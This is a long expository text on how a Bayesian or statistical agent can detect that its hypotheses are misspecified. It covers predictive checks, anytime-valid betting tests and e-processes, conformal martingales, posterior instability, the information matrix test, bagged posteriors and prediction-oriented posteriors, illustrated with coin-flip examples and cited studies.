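Images and long recordings are hard to compare directly, so researchers often compress them first. In 2021 Marvin Schmitt and colleagues proposed training a neural network to summarize each dataset so that the summaries of simulated data follow a bell curve. They then used the MMD to test whether the summaries of real data follow it too.

A compressed summary can leave out the evidence that the simulator is wrong. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) points out that whether an error is detectable can depend entirely on the summary. A network that learns only what it needs to estimate a coin's bias could keep the number of heads and discard the order of the flips, so no test on its summaries would find a repeating pattern. Richer summaries are more likely to reveal errors and allow more precise estimates, but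 those estimates are less robust when the simulator is wrong.

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) partly avoids this by comparing a summary with the full data. A network learns to predict the full data from the summary alone, and the method measures how far the real data are from that prediction. It corrects the summary only if the distance exceeds a threshold, which it sets using simulations held back from training. In a test with bell-shaped data, some contamination was too small to push the distance over the threshold, so the method left it uncorrected.

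A failed check on a simulator has one more possible cause than a failed check on a coin. If data simulated from the estimated posterior don't look like the real data, the simulator may be wrong, or the network may have estimated the posterior badly. An agent can test the network separately on data simulated from known parameters. But a network that does well on simulated data can still do badly on real data if the simulator is wrong.

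### Whether checking is part of Bayesian reasoning

Gelman and Shalizi argue that good Bayesian statistics depends on checking the model, and that this checking is not Bayesian updating. They compare a statistician using Bayesian software to an employer who can't fully supervise an employee. The software assigns probability one to its set of hypotheses, though the statistician doesn't believe any of them is exactly true. Updating can't reveal that the whole set is wrong, so the statistician has to check for that by other means.

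Their main example is a study of American voters. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on voting everywhere. When they plotted the data against the model's predictions, they saw that the model didn't fit. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found a much bigger gap between how rich and poor people voted in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, this model also failed when they tried to include ethnic groups, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

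They assume the model is false, so they run checks to find the particular errors that would spoil the conclusions they care about. Passing a check therefore means little unless the model would probably have failed it if the error were there.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that checks are important but objects to rejecting a model without an alternative. In his example, 50 data points follow a slight upward curve, and the model fits a straight line. To detect the curve, he calculates how far the two end points lie above the line minus how far the two middle points do. The p-value is 0.116, so the check doesn't reject the straight line. He then fits a model that adds a curvature term and allows for outliers. The estimated curvature is 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, well above zero.

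The example is less damaging to predictive checks than it looks, because his statistic uses only 4 of the 50 points and a single outlier among them could dominate it. A statistic that used all the points would probably have found the curve. It is harder to answer his other complaint, that an analyst can keep trying statistics until one gives the desired p-value, whether small to reject the model or large to keep it.

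Kruschke also suggests that noticing a pattern in a graph may itself be Bayesian, since on some theories of perception the mind infers which of a large set of possible patterns is present. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, likewise accept much of Gelman and Shalizi's criticism of the usual account of Bayesian statistics, but would keep Bayesian confirmation as the central method. Their humble Bayesian checks her models and asks whether conclusions drawn within them can reasonably support conclusions about the world.

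Much of this dispute is about whether to call the person doing the checking a Bayesian. If that person has a set of alternative hypotheses in mind, a Bayesian description of the check is at least possible. An agent like the coin agent has no such set, so Gelman and Shalizi are right that any decision to distrust "30% heads" has to come from a rule outside its updating.

In *Incoherence of Bayesian data analysis*, a 2012 post, Gelman admits that his account has a gap because his method needs a person outside the model to draw graphs and inspect them. He asks how a computer could do this job without a "homunculus" inside it. A program can easily run a fixed list of checks after each fit, but it has to correct for the number of checks. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time, so each would need a rate of about 0.25% to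 keep the total near 5%. Inventing a new statistic when every check passes is much harder to automate, though researchers have begun to try it with language models.

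## How can an agent keep testing as data arrive?

A predictive check compares a finished dataset with simulations, but an agent learning from a stream of observations never has a finished dataset. The agent could repeat an ordinary test whenever more data arrive, but the false-alarm rate applies only if the test is used once. If an agent tests a correct hypothesis at the 5% level after every 100 coin flips, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred.

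If the agent never stops testing, it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The z-score after 10,000 flips is almost independent of the z-score after 100, because 99% of the flips are new, and the z-score after a million flips is almost independent of both. The agent therefore runs an unlimited number of almost independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about collecting data until a result is significant back to 1940, when William Feller noticed the practice in research on extrasensory perception. Francis Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Despite these warnings, 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted in an anonymous survey published in 2012 that they had checked whether their results were significant before deciding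 whether to collect more data.

The agent could halve the significance level with each test, using 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, so that the levels never add up to more than 5%. But the tenth test would then need a p-value below 0.005%, and the twentieth a p-value below 0.000005%.

### Betting against a hypothesis

A better method is to bet against the hypothesis at the odds it implies. The bettor is a second set of forecasts, which the agent can compute alongside its own. It starts with 1 unit of money and divides all of it between heads and tails before each flip, putting a share q(x) on each outcome x. If the hypothesis gives x a probability of p(x), the fair payout for a winning unit is 1/p(x). When x happens, the bettor's wealth is therefore multiplied by

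q(x) / p(x)

For example, a bettor who thinks the coin is fair bets half their wealth on each side. At the odds implied by the hypothesis of 30% heads, each head multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each tail by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71.

If the hypothesis is true, the multiplier has an average of Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain, however cleverly it chooses its bets. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved a stronger result, now called Ville's inequality. If p is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

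P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To prove it, suppose the bettor quits as soon as its wealth reaches 1/α. Quitting doesn't make a fair game unfair, so the bettor's expected wealth after n flips is still 1. The cases in which the bettor has quit contribute at least (1/α) × P(quit by flip n) to that expectation. Wealth is never negative, so this contribution can't exceed 1, and the probability of having quit is at most α. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds for a game that never ends.

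The agent can therefore check the bettor's wealth after every flip and stop at any time. If it raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%.

### Betting against the whole set

The coin agent has two hypotheses, so the bettor plays two games at once, making the same forecasts in each. The agent counts only the smaller of the two fortunes:

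q(data) / max P(data | h)

where the maximum is over all hypotheses h in the set. If one of them is true, the smaller fortune can't exceed the fortune the bettor made against that one, so Ville's inequality still applies. This running minimum is an e-process.

Suppose the bettor knows nothing about the coin's bias and forecasts with Laplace's rule, which is equivalent to starting with a uniform prior over every bias. The rule gives a particular sequence with 50 heads in 100 flips a probability of 1/(101 × C(100, 50)), about 9.8 × 10⁻³², where C(100, 50) is the number of such sequences. The bettor's fortune against each hypothesis is this probability divided by the hypothesis's likelihood, which comes to 760 against "30% heads" and about 610 million against "80% heads". The smaller fortune is 760, so the agent can reject the whole set at a level of 1/760, or about 0.0013. For the agent whose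 coin does land heads 30% of the time, the bettor's fortune against "30% heads" falls to 0.23 after 8 heads in 25 flips.

The ordinary p-value for 50 heads under "30% heads" was about 1 in 45,000. The bet gives much weaker evidence from the same flips because it must remain valid whenever the agent looks. The Bayes factor from the earlier comparison was about 1,500, twice the bet's 760, because it divides by the average of the two likelihoods instead of the larger one. With the average, Ville's inequality limits the false-alarm rate only on average over the prior, and the rate could be higher under one of the hypotheses.

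It might seem simpler to have one bettor whose every bet is fair under both hypotheses. But if the bet pays a on heads and b on tails, it must satisfy

0.3a + 0.7b ≤ 1 and 0.8a + 0.2b ≤ 1

Adding 60% of the first condition to 40% of the second gives 0.5a + 0.5b ≤ 1, so such a bettor can't profit from a fair coin. Its bets would also have to be fair if someone secretly chose between the two biased coins before each flip, and those flips could look exactly like a fair coin's. The two parallel games avoid this problem because they require each hypothesis to keep the same bias on every flip.

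*Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves a more extreme version for an agent that considers every possible bias of a coin. A single bettor's wealth could then never grow. Its bets would have to be fair both for coins that almost always land heads and for coins that almost always land tails, so neither heads nor tails could pay more than the amount bet. An e-process can still detect some cases where every hypothesis in this set is wrong, as the repeating pattern below shows.

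### How fast the evidence grows

If P* is the true process and the flips are independent, the bettor's average gain against a hypothesis h, in bits per flip, is

KL(P* ‖ h) − KL(P* ‖ q)

The bettor profits in the long run only if its forecasts are closer to the truth than the hypothesis is. The highest possible growth rate of its money against the whole set is the KL divergence from P* to the nearest hypothesis. For the fair coin this is 0.126 bits per flip, so a bettor who knew the coin was fair would turn 1 into 1,000 (a gain of 10 bits) in about 79 flips. If the coin landed heads 35% of the time, the rate would be 0.008 bits per flip and the same gain would take about 1,200 flips.

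A bettor who has to learn the coin's bias falls only slightly behind one who knows it. With equal numbers of heads and tails, a bettor who uses Laplace's rule is 3 bits behind after 100 flips, 4.7 after 1,000 and 6.3 after 10,000. After 10,000 flips, the bettor who knows the bias has gained 1,258 bits.

A bettor with bad forecasts can lose money even if the hypothesis is false. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time and a bettor who assumes 80%, which makes the test powerless. The original agent's updating has the same weakness. Its posterior odds equal its prior odds multiplied by the fortune a bettor would make from $1 by betting on "80% heads" against "30% heads". That fortune shrinks on a fair coin, so the agent gets no warning that both hypotheses are wrong.

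A bettor also needs to avoid going broke. If the coin is fair, a bettor who puts everything on heads against "30% heads" multiplies its money by 1.67 per flip on average, but the first tail leaves it with nothing left to bet. Ramdas and colleagues therefore choose bets that maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, a rule that John Kelly popularized in 1956.

### Finding a repeating pattern

A bettor can exploit only the patterns its forecasts can represent. In the earlier example, an agent believed a coin was fair, but the coin kept repeating tails, tails, heads, heads, a pattern that passes any test on single flips or neighbouring pairs. Three bettors, all using Laplace's rule, bet against the fair-coin hypothesis. The first tracks only the overall share of heads, the second keeps separate counts for flips that follow a head and flips that follow a tail, and the third keeps separate counts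 for each combination of the previous two flips.

| What the bettor remembers | Wealth after 23 flips | Wealth after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heads | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Previous flip | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Previous two flips | 1,387 | 7.5 × 10²³ |

The bettor with two flips of memory wins because the previous two flips always determine the next one. For example, a head always follows two tails. The first time a combination comes up, Laplace's rule assigns each outcome a probability of 1/2, so the bettor gains nothing. The next time, it assigns the correct outcome a probability of 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5. After a combination has come up m times, the bets that followed it have multiplied the bettor's wealth by 2ᵐ/(m + 1). After 23 flips, one combination has come up six times and the other three have come up five times each, so the bettor's wealth is 2²¹/(7 × 6³), or 1,387.

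The test also rejects all the hypotheses of an agent that considers every fixed bias. The best bias makes those 23 flips only about 2% more likely than a fair coin does, so dividing by its likelihood instead of the fair coin's still gives more than 1,300.

An agent that doesn't know how much memory it needs can give half its starting money to the bettor with no memory, a quarter to the bettor with one flip, an eighth to the bettor with two, and so on. The combined game is still fair if the agent chooses these shares before seeing the data. Against the repeating pattern, the combined wealth passes 1,000 after 26 flips, only three flips later than the best single bettor. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) applies this idea to physical models. Each bettor looks for a different structure in the errors that remain after fitting, and if one bettor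 has the right structure, the combined wealth grows without limit.

Freedman's limits on tests of independence apply to bettors too, so someone still has to choose which patterns to look for.

### Universal inference

The coin calculation is a special case of a general method that Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019) developed in *Universal Inference*. The method works for any hypothesis set whose largest likelihood can be computed. The bettor forecasts each new observation from the earlier ones. The agent then divides the product of those forecasts by the largest likelihood that any hypothesis in its set gives to all the data so far. Overestimating that likelihood is also safe, because it only makes the alarm less sensitive.

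In the version of the method for a fixed dataset, the agent uses half the data to choose an alternative and the other half to compare it with the hypotheses in its set. If each half of 100 flips has 25 heads, the agent chooses a fair coin as the alternative. The second half is (0.25/0.21)²⁵, or about 78, times as likely under a fair coin as under "30% heads". The running version reached 760 because the agent bets on all 100 flips.

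Universal inference is most useful when the standard approximations behind ordinary likelihood tests fail, as they do when an agent tests whether its data come from one bell curve or a mixture of two. Wasserman and colleagues simulated this problem with 200 observations and a false-alarm limit of 10%. Universal inference gave almost no false alarms and had reasonable power once each centre was more than one standard deviation from the midpoint between them. A test based on resampling detected more mixtures, but nobody has proved a limit on its false alarms.

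For a fixed dataset, an ordinary likelihood test is usually a better choice than universal inference when one is available. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) estimates that universal inference is typically less efficient by a factor of about 2 to 4. But *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) reports that universal inference is the only known valid test for whether a density is log-concave, a shape with one peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially.

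### Monitoring a moving agent

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) uses betting to check the models behind safety guarantees for autonomous agents. Engineers can sometimes prove that an agent will behave safely, but the proof covers only the environments that the model allows. The model gives a range of probabilities for each action's outcomes, and the true probabilities may vary within those ranges from step to step. A single bettor is enough to test a model of this kind. The paper also proves that for any valid monitor, some betting monitor raises the alarm at least as early.

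In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line of 13 cells. According to the model, an intended move succeeds between 65% and 85% of the time, and otherwise the agent moves the other way. In reality, wind pushes it to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%. The agent tries to go left on 90% of its turns, and the false-alarm limit is 5%. These are the approximate average times to an alarm:

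| What the bettor learns | Steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it already knows the true wind | 130 |
| How the odds depend on the agent's coordinates | 350 |
| How often the more and less probable outcomes occur | 1,200 |
| A separate probability for every move from every cell | 2,100 |

The slowest bettor could eventually learn everything about the wind, but it has to learn each cell separately. The bettor that uses coordinates can apply what it learns in one cell to the others.

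The bettor that uses only predicted probabilities misses errors that cancel out on average. Outcomes that the model's central estimate puts at 25% happen 5% of the time when the agent moves right and 45% of the time when it moves left. If the agent moves each way equally often, the average is 25%, so this bettor never gains anything. In experiments with 925 monitoring problems in 23 environments, monitors missed far fewer errors when they had useful information about the agent's situation.

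### Testing whether the data come from one source

Some betting methods need no list of hypotheses. They test whether the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same observations is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, whatever the distribution is. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews tests of this assumption that use conformal test martingales. (A martingale is the wealth of a bettor in a fair game.) They work as follows:

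1. Give each observation a score for how strange it is compared with the others so far.
2. Find the share of observations that are at least as strange as the newest one, breaking ties at random. This is the conformal p-value.
3. Bet that these p-values are not spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the observations are exchangeable, the newest one is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bettor who expects strange observations could multiply its wealth by 1/(2√p) each time. This factor averages 1 when the p-values are spread evenly. A p-value of 0.05 would multiply the bettor's wealth by 2.24, and a p-value of 0.5 would multiply it by 0.71.

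The bettor must see only the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a bettor who could use the full data could not make money from any bet that is fair under every exchangeable process. *Testing exchangeability* found this obstacle for a single bettor, and hiding information is another way to avoid it. *Conformal testing* (2021) applies the method to binary sequences, such as coin flips, in which each outcome may depend on the one before.

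### Always wrong, or wrong since yesterday

A conformal bettor would never find the original coin agent's error, because the flips of a fair coin are exchangeable. That makes it useful alongside a bet against the hypothesis set, since the two respond differently to a set that was always wrong and a world that changed:

| What the coin does | Bet against "30%" and "80%" | Conformal bet |
|---|---|---|
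| Lands heads 30% of the time throughout | Doesn't grow | Doesn't grow |
| Is fair throughout | Grows from the start | Doesn't grow |
| Lands heads 30% of the time, then someone swaps it for a fair coin | Grows after the swap | Can grow after the swap |
| Repeats tails, tails, heads, heads throughout | Grows from the start | Can grow from the start |

A failure of exchangeability doesn't prove that the world changed, because the flips may have depended on each other all along, as in the last row. The agent also has to look at when the wealth began to grow.

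A bettor that has been playing for a long time may react slowly to a change. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time for 200 flips, and then someone swaps it for a fair one. A bettor that assumes a fair coin loses 0.119 bits per flip before the swap, which leaves it with about one 14-millionth of its starting money. It then needs about 189 flips to recover its losses and another 79 to reach 1,000 times its starting money.

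The agent can avoid this delay with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which starts a new bettor with 1 unit before every flip and adds up all the bettors' fortunes. A related method, CUSUM, uses only the largest fortune. The bettor that starts at the swap has no losses to recover, so it reaches 1,000 in about 79 flips.

Restarting weakens the guarantee. If "30% heads" is true, the total grows by 1 unit per flip on average, because each flip adds one new unit and the existing bets are fair. The average number of flips before a false alarm therefore equals the average total when the alarm goes off. If the threshold is 1,000, false alarms come at least 1,000 flips apart on average, but one will come eventually. Vovk describes conformal versions of both procedures and proves limits on how often they give false alarms. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses conformal bets to decide when a prediction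 program needs retraining.

The richest bettor's starting time also indicates when the hypotheses began to fail. If the coin was always fair, the richest bettor probably started near the first flip. If someone swapped the coin after 200 flips, the richest bettor probably started near flip 201, though this estimate can easily be off by 20 or 30 flips. No such method can distinguish a set of hypotheses that was never right from one that stopped being right just before the agent began keeping records.

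### Passing a test without knowing anything

An agent can also keep checking whether its forecasts are calibrated, but a forecaster who randomizes can pass that check without understanding the process that generates the data. Foster and Vohra survey the attempts to find a test that such a forecaster would fail.

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni studied tests of forecasters that reach a verdict after a fixed number of observations. He proved that if any such test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least, say, 95% of the time, then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the process can also pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes are.

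The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the outcomes, possibly at random. If the opponent announced the probabilities it was using, the forecaster could repeat them and pass, because the test passes forecasts that match the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do equally well without the announcement if it draws its forecasts at random from a suitable distribution.

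Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni tried to avoid the impossibility result by letting a test run forever, so that it can fail a forecaster at some point but never finally pass one. They found such a test that an ignorant forecaster can't beat, though it may take extremely long to fail one. The test also requires the forecasts that the forecaster would have made if events had gone differently. When they allowed the test to use only the forecasts actually made, the impossibility result applied again.

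Cheating may require a lot of computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if it can factor large numbers efficiently, which most experts consider infeasible. Another approach is to compare two forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of them knows the true process, a simple test similar to a likelihood ratio can identify which one. Olszewski and Sandroni found that if neither knows it, both can still pass with false forecasts.

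A forecaster can also cheat a betting test. If it knows the bettor's forecast q before each round, it can announce p = q, so every multiplier is 1 and the bettor's wealth never changes. On the repeating pattern, a forecaster that copies the bettor that remembers only one flip never sets off that bettor's alarm and never finds the pattern.

The coin agent can't cheat this way, because its two hypotheses assign a probability to every sequence before the first flip. But an agent that revises its hypotheses whenever a known test fails can learn to pass that test without getting closer to the truth. So it should test the revised hypotheses on new data, against bettors including some whose forecasts it did not use in the revision.

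## What warning signs appear in the agent's own beliefs?

An agent can also check its own posterior for warning signs, using only the hypotheses it already has. By contrast, a betting test needs forecasts from outside the hypothesis set, and a predictive check needs someone to choose a statistic.

### Certainty that keeps reversing

Suppose the agent's hypotheses are "20% heads" and "80% heads", and the coin is fair. The two are equally far from the truth, so there is no single nearest hypothesis for the posterior to settle on. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "80% heads" by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. Starting from equal priors, the log odds are

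ln(odds) = (heads − tails) × ln 4

If the coin is fair, the log odds between the two hypotheses follow a random walk, moving up or down by ln 4 with each flip. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, and 4¹⁰ is about a million. So 55 heads give odds of about a million to one for "80% heads", and 45 heads give the same odds for "20% heads". More flips make the agent more certain, though they contain no information about which hypothesis is better. The chance that neither hypothesis has a posterior above 99% is 24% after 100 flips and 2.4% after 10,000. The walk also keeps returning to zero, so the agent keeps switching from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

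The agent can look for such reversals by splitting its data into batches. If "80% heads" is true, only about one in 2,700 batches of 25 flips favours the wrong hypothesis, so four batches should all favour the same hypothesis more than 99.8% of the time. If the coin is fair, all four favour the same hypothesis only one time in eight.

Biologists have met this problem when working out how species are related. Each of their hypotheses combines an evolutionary tree with a model of how DNA changes, and the model is always a simplification. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) reports that the first Bayesian analysis of this kind gave one tree of five ape species a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 sites in the DNA. Posteriors near 100% are now so common that biologists often report only the lower ones. Yet analyses of DNA and of the proteins it encodes can produce different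 trees for the same species, each with very high probability.

Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species that all split from a common point at once, so the three possible trees with two-way splits were equally good. Some sites changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed a single rate for all sites. With enough data, one tree received nearly all the probability, but the favored tree varied at random from one dataset to the next.

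Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause similar problems. In another simulation, one tree was correct but two of its splits were close together. With 10,000 sites, the correct tree had a posterior below 1% in a quarter of the datasets, and a wrong tree had a posterior above 99% in a sixth of them. The same thing happens with a fair coin and the hypotheses "42% heads" and "60% heads". After 1,000 flips, the worse hypothesis, "60% heads", has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of runs. The posterior eventually favors the better hypothesis, but the risk of such a mistake stays above 1% until about 11,600 flips.

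### Averaging over resampled data

*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) proposes a remedy that also reveals the instability. The agent draws a new dataset from its observations with replacement, so some flips appear several times and others not at all. It computes the posterior for this dataset, repeats the process about 100 times, and averages the posteriors.

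With 55 heads in 100 flips, about 18% of the resampled datasets have 50 heads or fewer. The averaged posterior for "80% heads" is therefore about 84%, while the ordinary posterior is 99.9999%. If the coin had landed heads 80 times, almost every resampled dataset would favour "80% heads", and both posteriors would be close to 100%. A large difference between the two posteriors is a warning that the ordinary one depends on chance features of the sample.

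Huggins and Miller prove that when two hypotheses are tied, the ordinary posterior ends up near 0 or 1, while the posterior averaged over resampled datasets is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the resampled datasets are suitably smaller, the averaged posterior approaches one half, but the agent then also becomes more cautious when one of its hypotheses is right.

A test of the method used DNA from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, with five models of evolution. Each model yielded a set of evolutionary trees that together held 99% of the posterior probability. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest model's set shared at most 0.2% of its probability with any other model's set. With averaged posteriors, the overlap between models was typically 30% to 50%.

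Instability is mainly a sign that hypotheses are close competitors, so many errors don't produce it. The hypotheses "40% heads" and "42% heads" both underestimate a fair coin's chance of heads, and Yang and Zhu note that the posterior settles on 42% without trouble. The original agent, with "30% heads" and "80% heads", would get only a brief warning, because its averaged posterior for "30% heads" rises from about 89% after 50 heads in 100 flips to 99.99% after 500 heads in 1,000.

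This warning sign can also appear when the truth is in the agent's set of hypotheses. Yang and Zhu give the example of an accurate balance and two hypotheses, one that it reads too low and one that it reads too high. Both allow arbitrarily small errors, so both can describe the balance to any desired accuracy. The posterior still varies at random between datasets, however many measurements each contains.

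### Two estimates of the same uncertainty

If the hypotheses form a continuous range, the agent has two ways to estimate its uncertainty, one from the curvature V of the log-likelihood and one that also uses J, the variation in its slope. In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White turned the equality of J and V in a well-specified set into the information matrix test. For a single parameter, let s(x) be the slope of the log-likelihood for observation x and s′(x) the rate at which that slope changes, both at the best-fitting value. The test computes

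D = (1/n) × Σ [s(xᵢ)² + s′(xᵢ)]

which estimates J − V and should be close to zero. The test statistic is nD²/W, where W estimates the variance of √n × D. With plenty of data from a well-specified set, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. With several parameters, J and V are matrices, and the test compares their entries.

For the earlier agent that estimates an average and assumes noise with variance 1, the slope for a measurement x is x − θ, where θ is the estimated average. The slope changes at a rate of −1 as θ increases, so D is the variance of the measurements minus 1. With 100 measurements and correct assumptions, D would usually be within about 0.3 of zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, D is about 8. If the standard deviation is 0.5, D is about −0.75, so the test also detects data that vary less than the agent assumes.

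The mismatch index in Huggins and Miller (2019), *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, measures the same discrepancy without any calculus. Let v be the ordinary posterior variance of a parameter and v* its variance under the averaged posterior, with resampled datasets the same size as the original. Then

index = 1 − 2v/v*

The averaged posterior includes the uncertainty within each posterior, 1/(nV), and the variation between resampled estimates, J/(nV²). If J equals V, the two parts are equal, v* is twice v, and the index is zero. In general the index is approximately (J − V)/(J + V), which gives 0.8 for the agent whose noise is three times as large as it assumes and −0.6 for the one whose noise is half as large. A positive index means the posterior is overconfident. In their later paper, Huggins and Miller suggest 0.3 as a rough cutoff for serious misspecification,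 which corresponds to J being 86% larger than V.

On real data, the index was 0.03 for a linear model of diabetes and 0.62 and 1.00 for models of house prices in Boston and California. The index can't rank models by how wrong they are. On the whale data, the simplest model of evolution scored 0.23, below the cutoff, while the most flexible DNA model scored 0.84. Huggins and Miller conclude that the index probably understates the simplest model's error. The index can also be undefined, either because of a severe mismatch or merely because there are too few data to identify the parameters.

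Both methods check whether the posterior has the right width, and a wrong hypothesis can pass. Suppose every measurement is exactly 1 above or 1 below the true average. The assumed bell curve is badly wrong, but its variance of 1 is correct, so J equals V and neither method gives a warning. If the agent also estimates the noise level, it will fit the variance, and White's test then checks whether the data are as symmetric as a bell curve and have tails of the right weight. A high noise estimate can also be a warning, and some robots use it as one.

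Coin flips are a particularly bad case because, for an agent that considers every bias, s(x)² and s′(x) cancel exactly for both heads and tails. D is therefore always zero, even if the coin repeats its last result 90% of the time and the true uncertainty is three times what the agent reports. Resampling individual flips doesn't help, because it destroys their order. The agent can detect the error by treating each block of ten flips as one observation. J is then about 5.4 times V, because long streaks make the number of heads vary more between blocks. But someone has to suspect that the order matters before using blocks.

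### An average that predicts better than its members

An agent can forecast by averaging over its posterior or by drawing one hypothesis from it. If averaging keeps a large advantage as data accumulate, no single hypothesis predicts as well as the average. The average's surprisal is never higher than the mean surprisal of the drawn hypotheses, because the logarithm is concave, and the gap disappears when the posterior settles on one hypothesis. For an agent that considers every possible bias of a coin that is actually fair, the gap is about 0.007 bits per flip after 100 flips and 0.00007 after 10,000.

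*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) demonstrated this with ordinary regression, which predicts one quantity from others. The hypotheses assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but in the simulated data about half of the points lay exactly at the origin with no noise, and the others were noisy. The hypotheses included the correct regression function, and the data had no outliers. Yet as data accumulated, the posterior moved to more complicated functions that predicted worse.

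This happened because an average of several functions can imitate noise that varies. If the functions agree at one point and disagree elsewhere, their average gives a narrow forecast at that point and wide forecasts elsewhere, which no single hypothesis in the set could do. Suppose the noise variance is 0.2 for half of the measurements and 1.8 for the rest. The best forecast with a constant variance of 1 then has a log loss 0.37 bits per measurement higher than a forecast with the right variances. Bayes' rule gives more weight to a collection of bad functions when they predict well together, even though each one predicts badly alone.

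An earlier example by Grünwald and John Langford was equally dramatic but used a very artificial model, so the regression experiment is better evidence that the problem could arise in practice. The experiment is still a simulation designed to produce the effect, and it doesn't show how often real data would.

The coin agent wouldn't see this sign for long. Its posterior is usually concentrated on one of its two hypotheses, so the average and a drawn hypothesis make the same forecast.

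A lasting advantage for the average forecast can also be a false alarm if the agent's set of hypotheses is too large to learn. Suppose each hypothesis is an endless list that specifies, for every flip, whether the chance of heads is 20% or 80%, and the agent considers all such lists equally likely. The agent learns nothing about the next entry from past flips, so its average forecast is always 50%. The log loss of a list drawn from the posterior will always be 0.32 bits per flip higher, on average, than that of the average forecast, whether the coin is fair or follows one of the lists. This warning sign is therefore useful only if the agent has reason to expect its posterior to settle.

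### Spread that does not shrink

If an average can predict better than any single hypothesis, the agent can choose the weights for that purpose. As Jewson explains, the ordinary posterior is the set of weights Q that minimizes

Σ E_Q[−log P(xᵢ | h)] + KL(Q ‖ prior)

where E_Q is the average over hypotheses with weights Q. The first term is the average surprisal of the individual hypotheses, and the second keeps the weights near the prior. A prediction-oriented posterior instead minimizes

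Σ −log E_Q[P(xᵢ | h)] + KL(Q ‖ prior)

The only change is that the average comes before the logarithm, so the first term is now the surprisal of the combined forecast.

This change is enough to reveal the original coin agent's error. The table shows the weight that each method gives to "80% heads" when the agent's other hypothesis is "30% heads" and the share of heads exactly matches the coin's bias:

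| Coin | Ordinary posterior, 100 flips | Prediction-oriented, 100 flips | Prediction-oriented, 10,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands heads 30% of the time | Almost 0% | 3% | 0.06% |
| Fair | 0.0001% | 40% | 40% |

If "30% heads" is true, both methods converge on it. If the coin is fair, the prediction-oriented weights stay near 60% and 40%, because that mixture predicts a 50% chance of heads.

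Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison between the ordinary and prediction-oriented posteriors into a test in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*. They measure the difference between the two posteriors' forecasts with the maximum mean discrepancy. They compare forecasts rather than the posteriors themselves because the prediction-oriented posterior seems to narrow more slowly than the ordinary one even when the hypotheses are right. To learn how large a difference chance would produce, they simulate many datasets from the ordinary posterior's average parameters and recompute both posteriors for each one.

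In simulated regression problems, the two sets of forecasts had similar spreads when the model was right. When it was wrong, the prediction-oriented forecasts were much wider, and the difference was far larger than in the simulated datasets. Errors were easier to detect with more observations and harder with more parameters. A proof that the rate of false alarms is limited covers only models that are linear in their parameters. It also relies on an unproven condition about how fast the difference shrinks.

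The method is meant for inverse problems, in which scientists infer hidden causes from indirect measurements. Liu and colleagues tried it on simulated seismic tomography, which maps the ground by timing waves that pass through it. Each of 16 sensors sent out a wave in turn, giving 256 readings. From these they estimated the wave speed in each of 441 grid squares, first with the correct sensor positions and then with some positions wrong.

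With the correct positions, the two posteriors looked almost identical. With the wrong positions, their estimates clearly differed, and the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors. Towards the centre of the map, though, the ordinary posterior was more uncertain, so a wider prediction-oriented posterior isn't a reliable sign in every part of a model. Computing both posteriors took only about twice as long as computing one, but the formal test would have been too slow, so Liu and colleagues judged the difference by eye. There were more unknowns than readings, so neither posterior could narrow everywhere. The case shows only that the comparison can reveal one fairly large error, which Liu and colleagues had introduced themselves.

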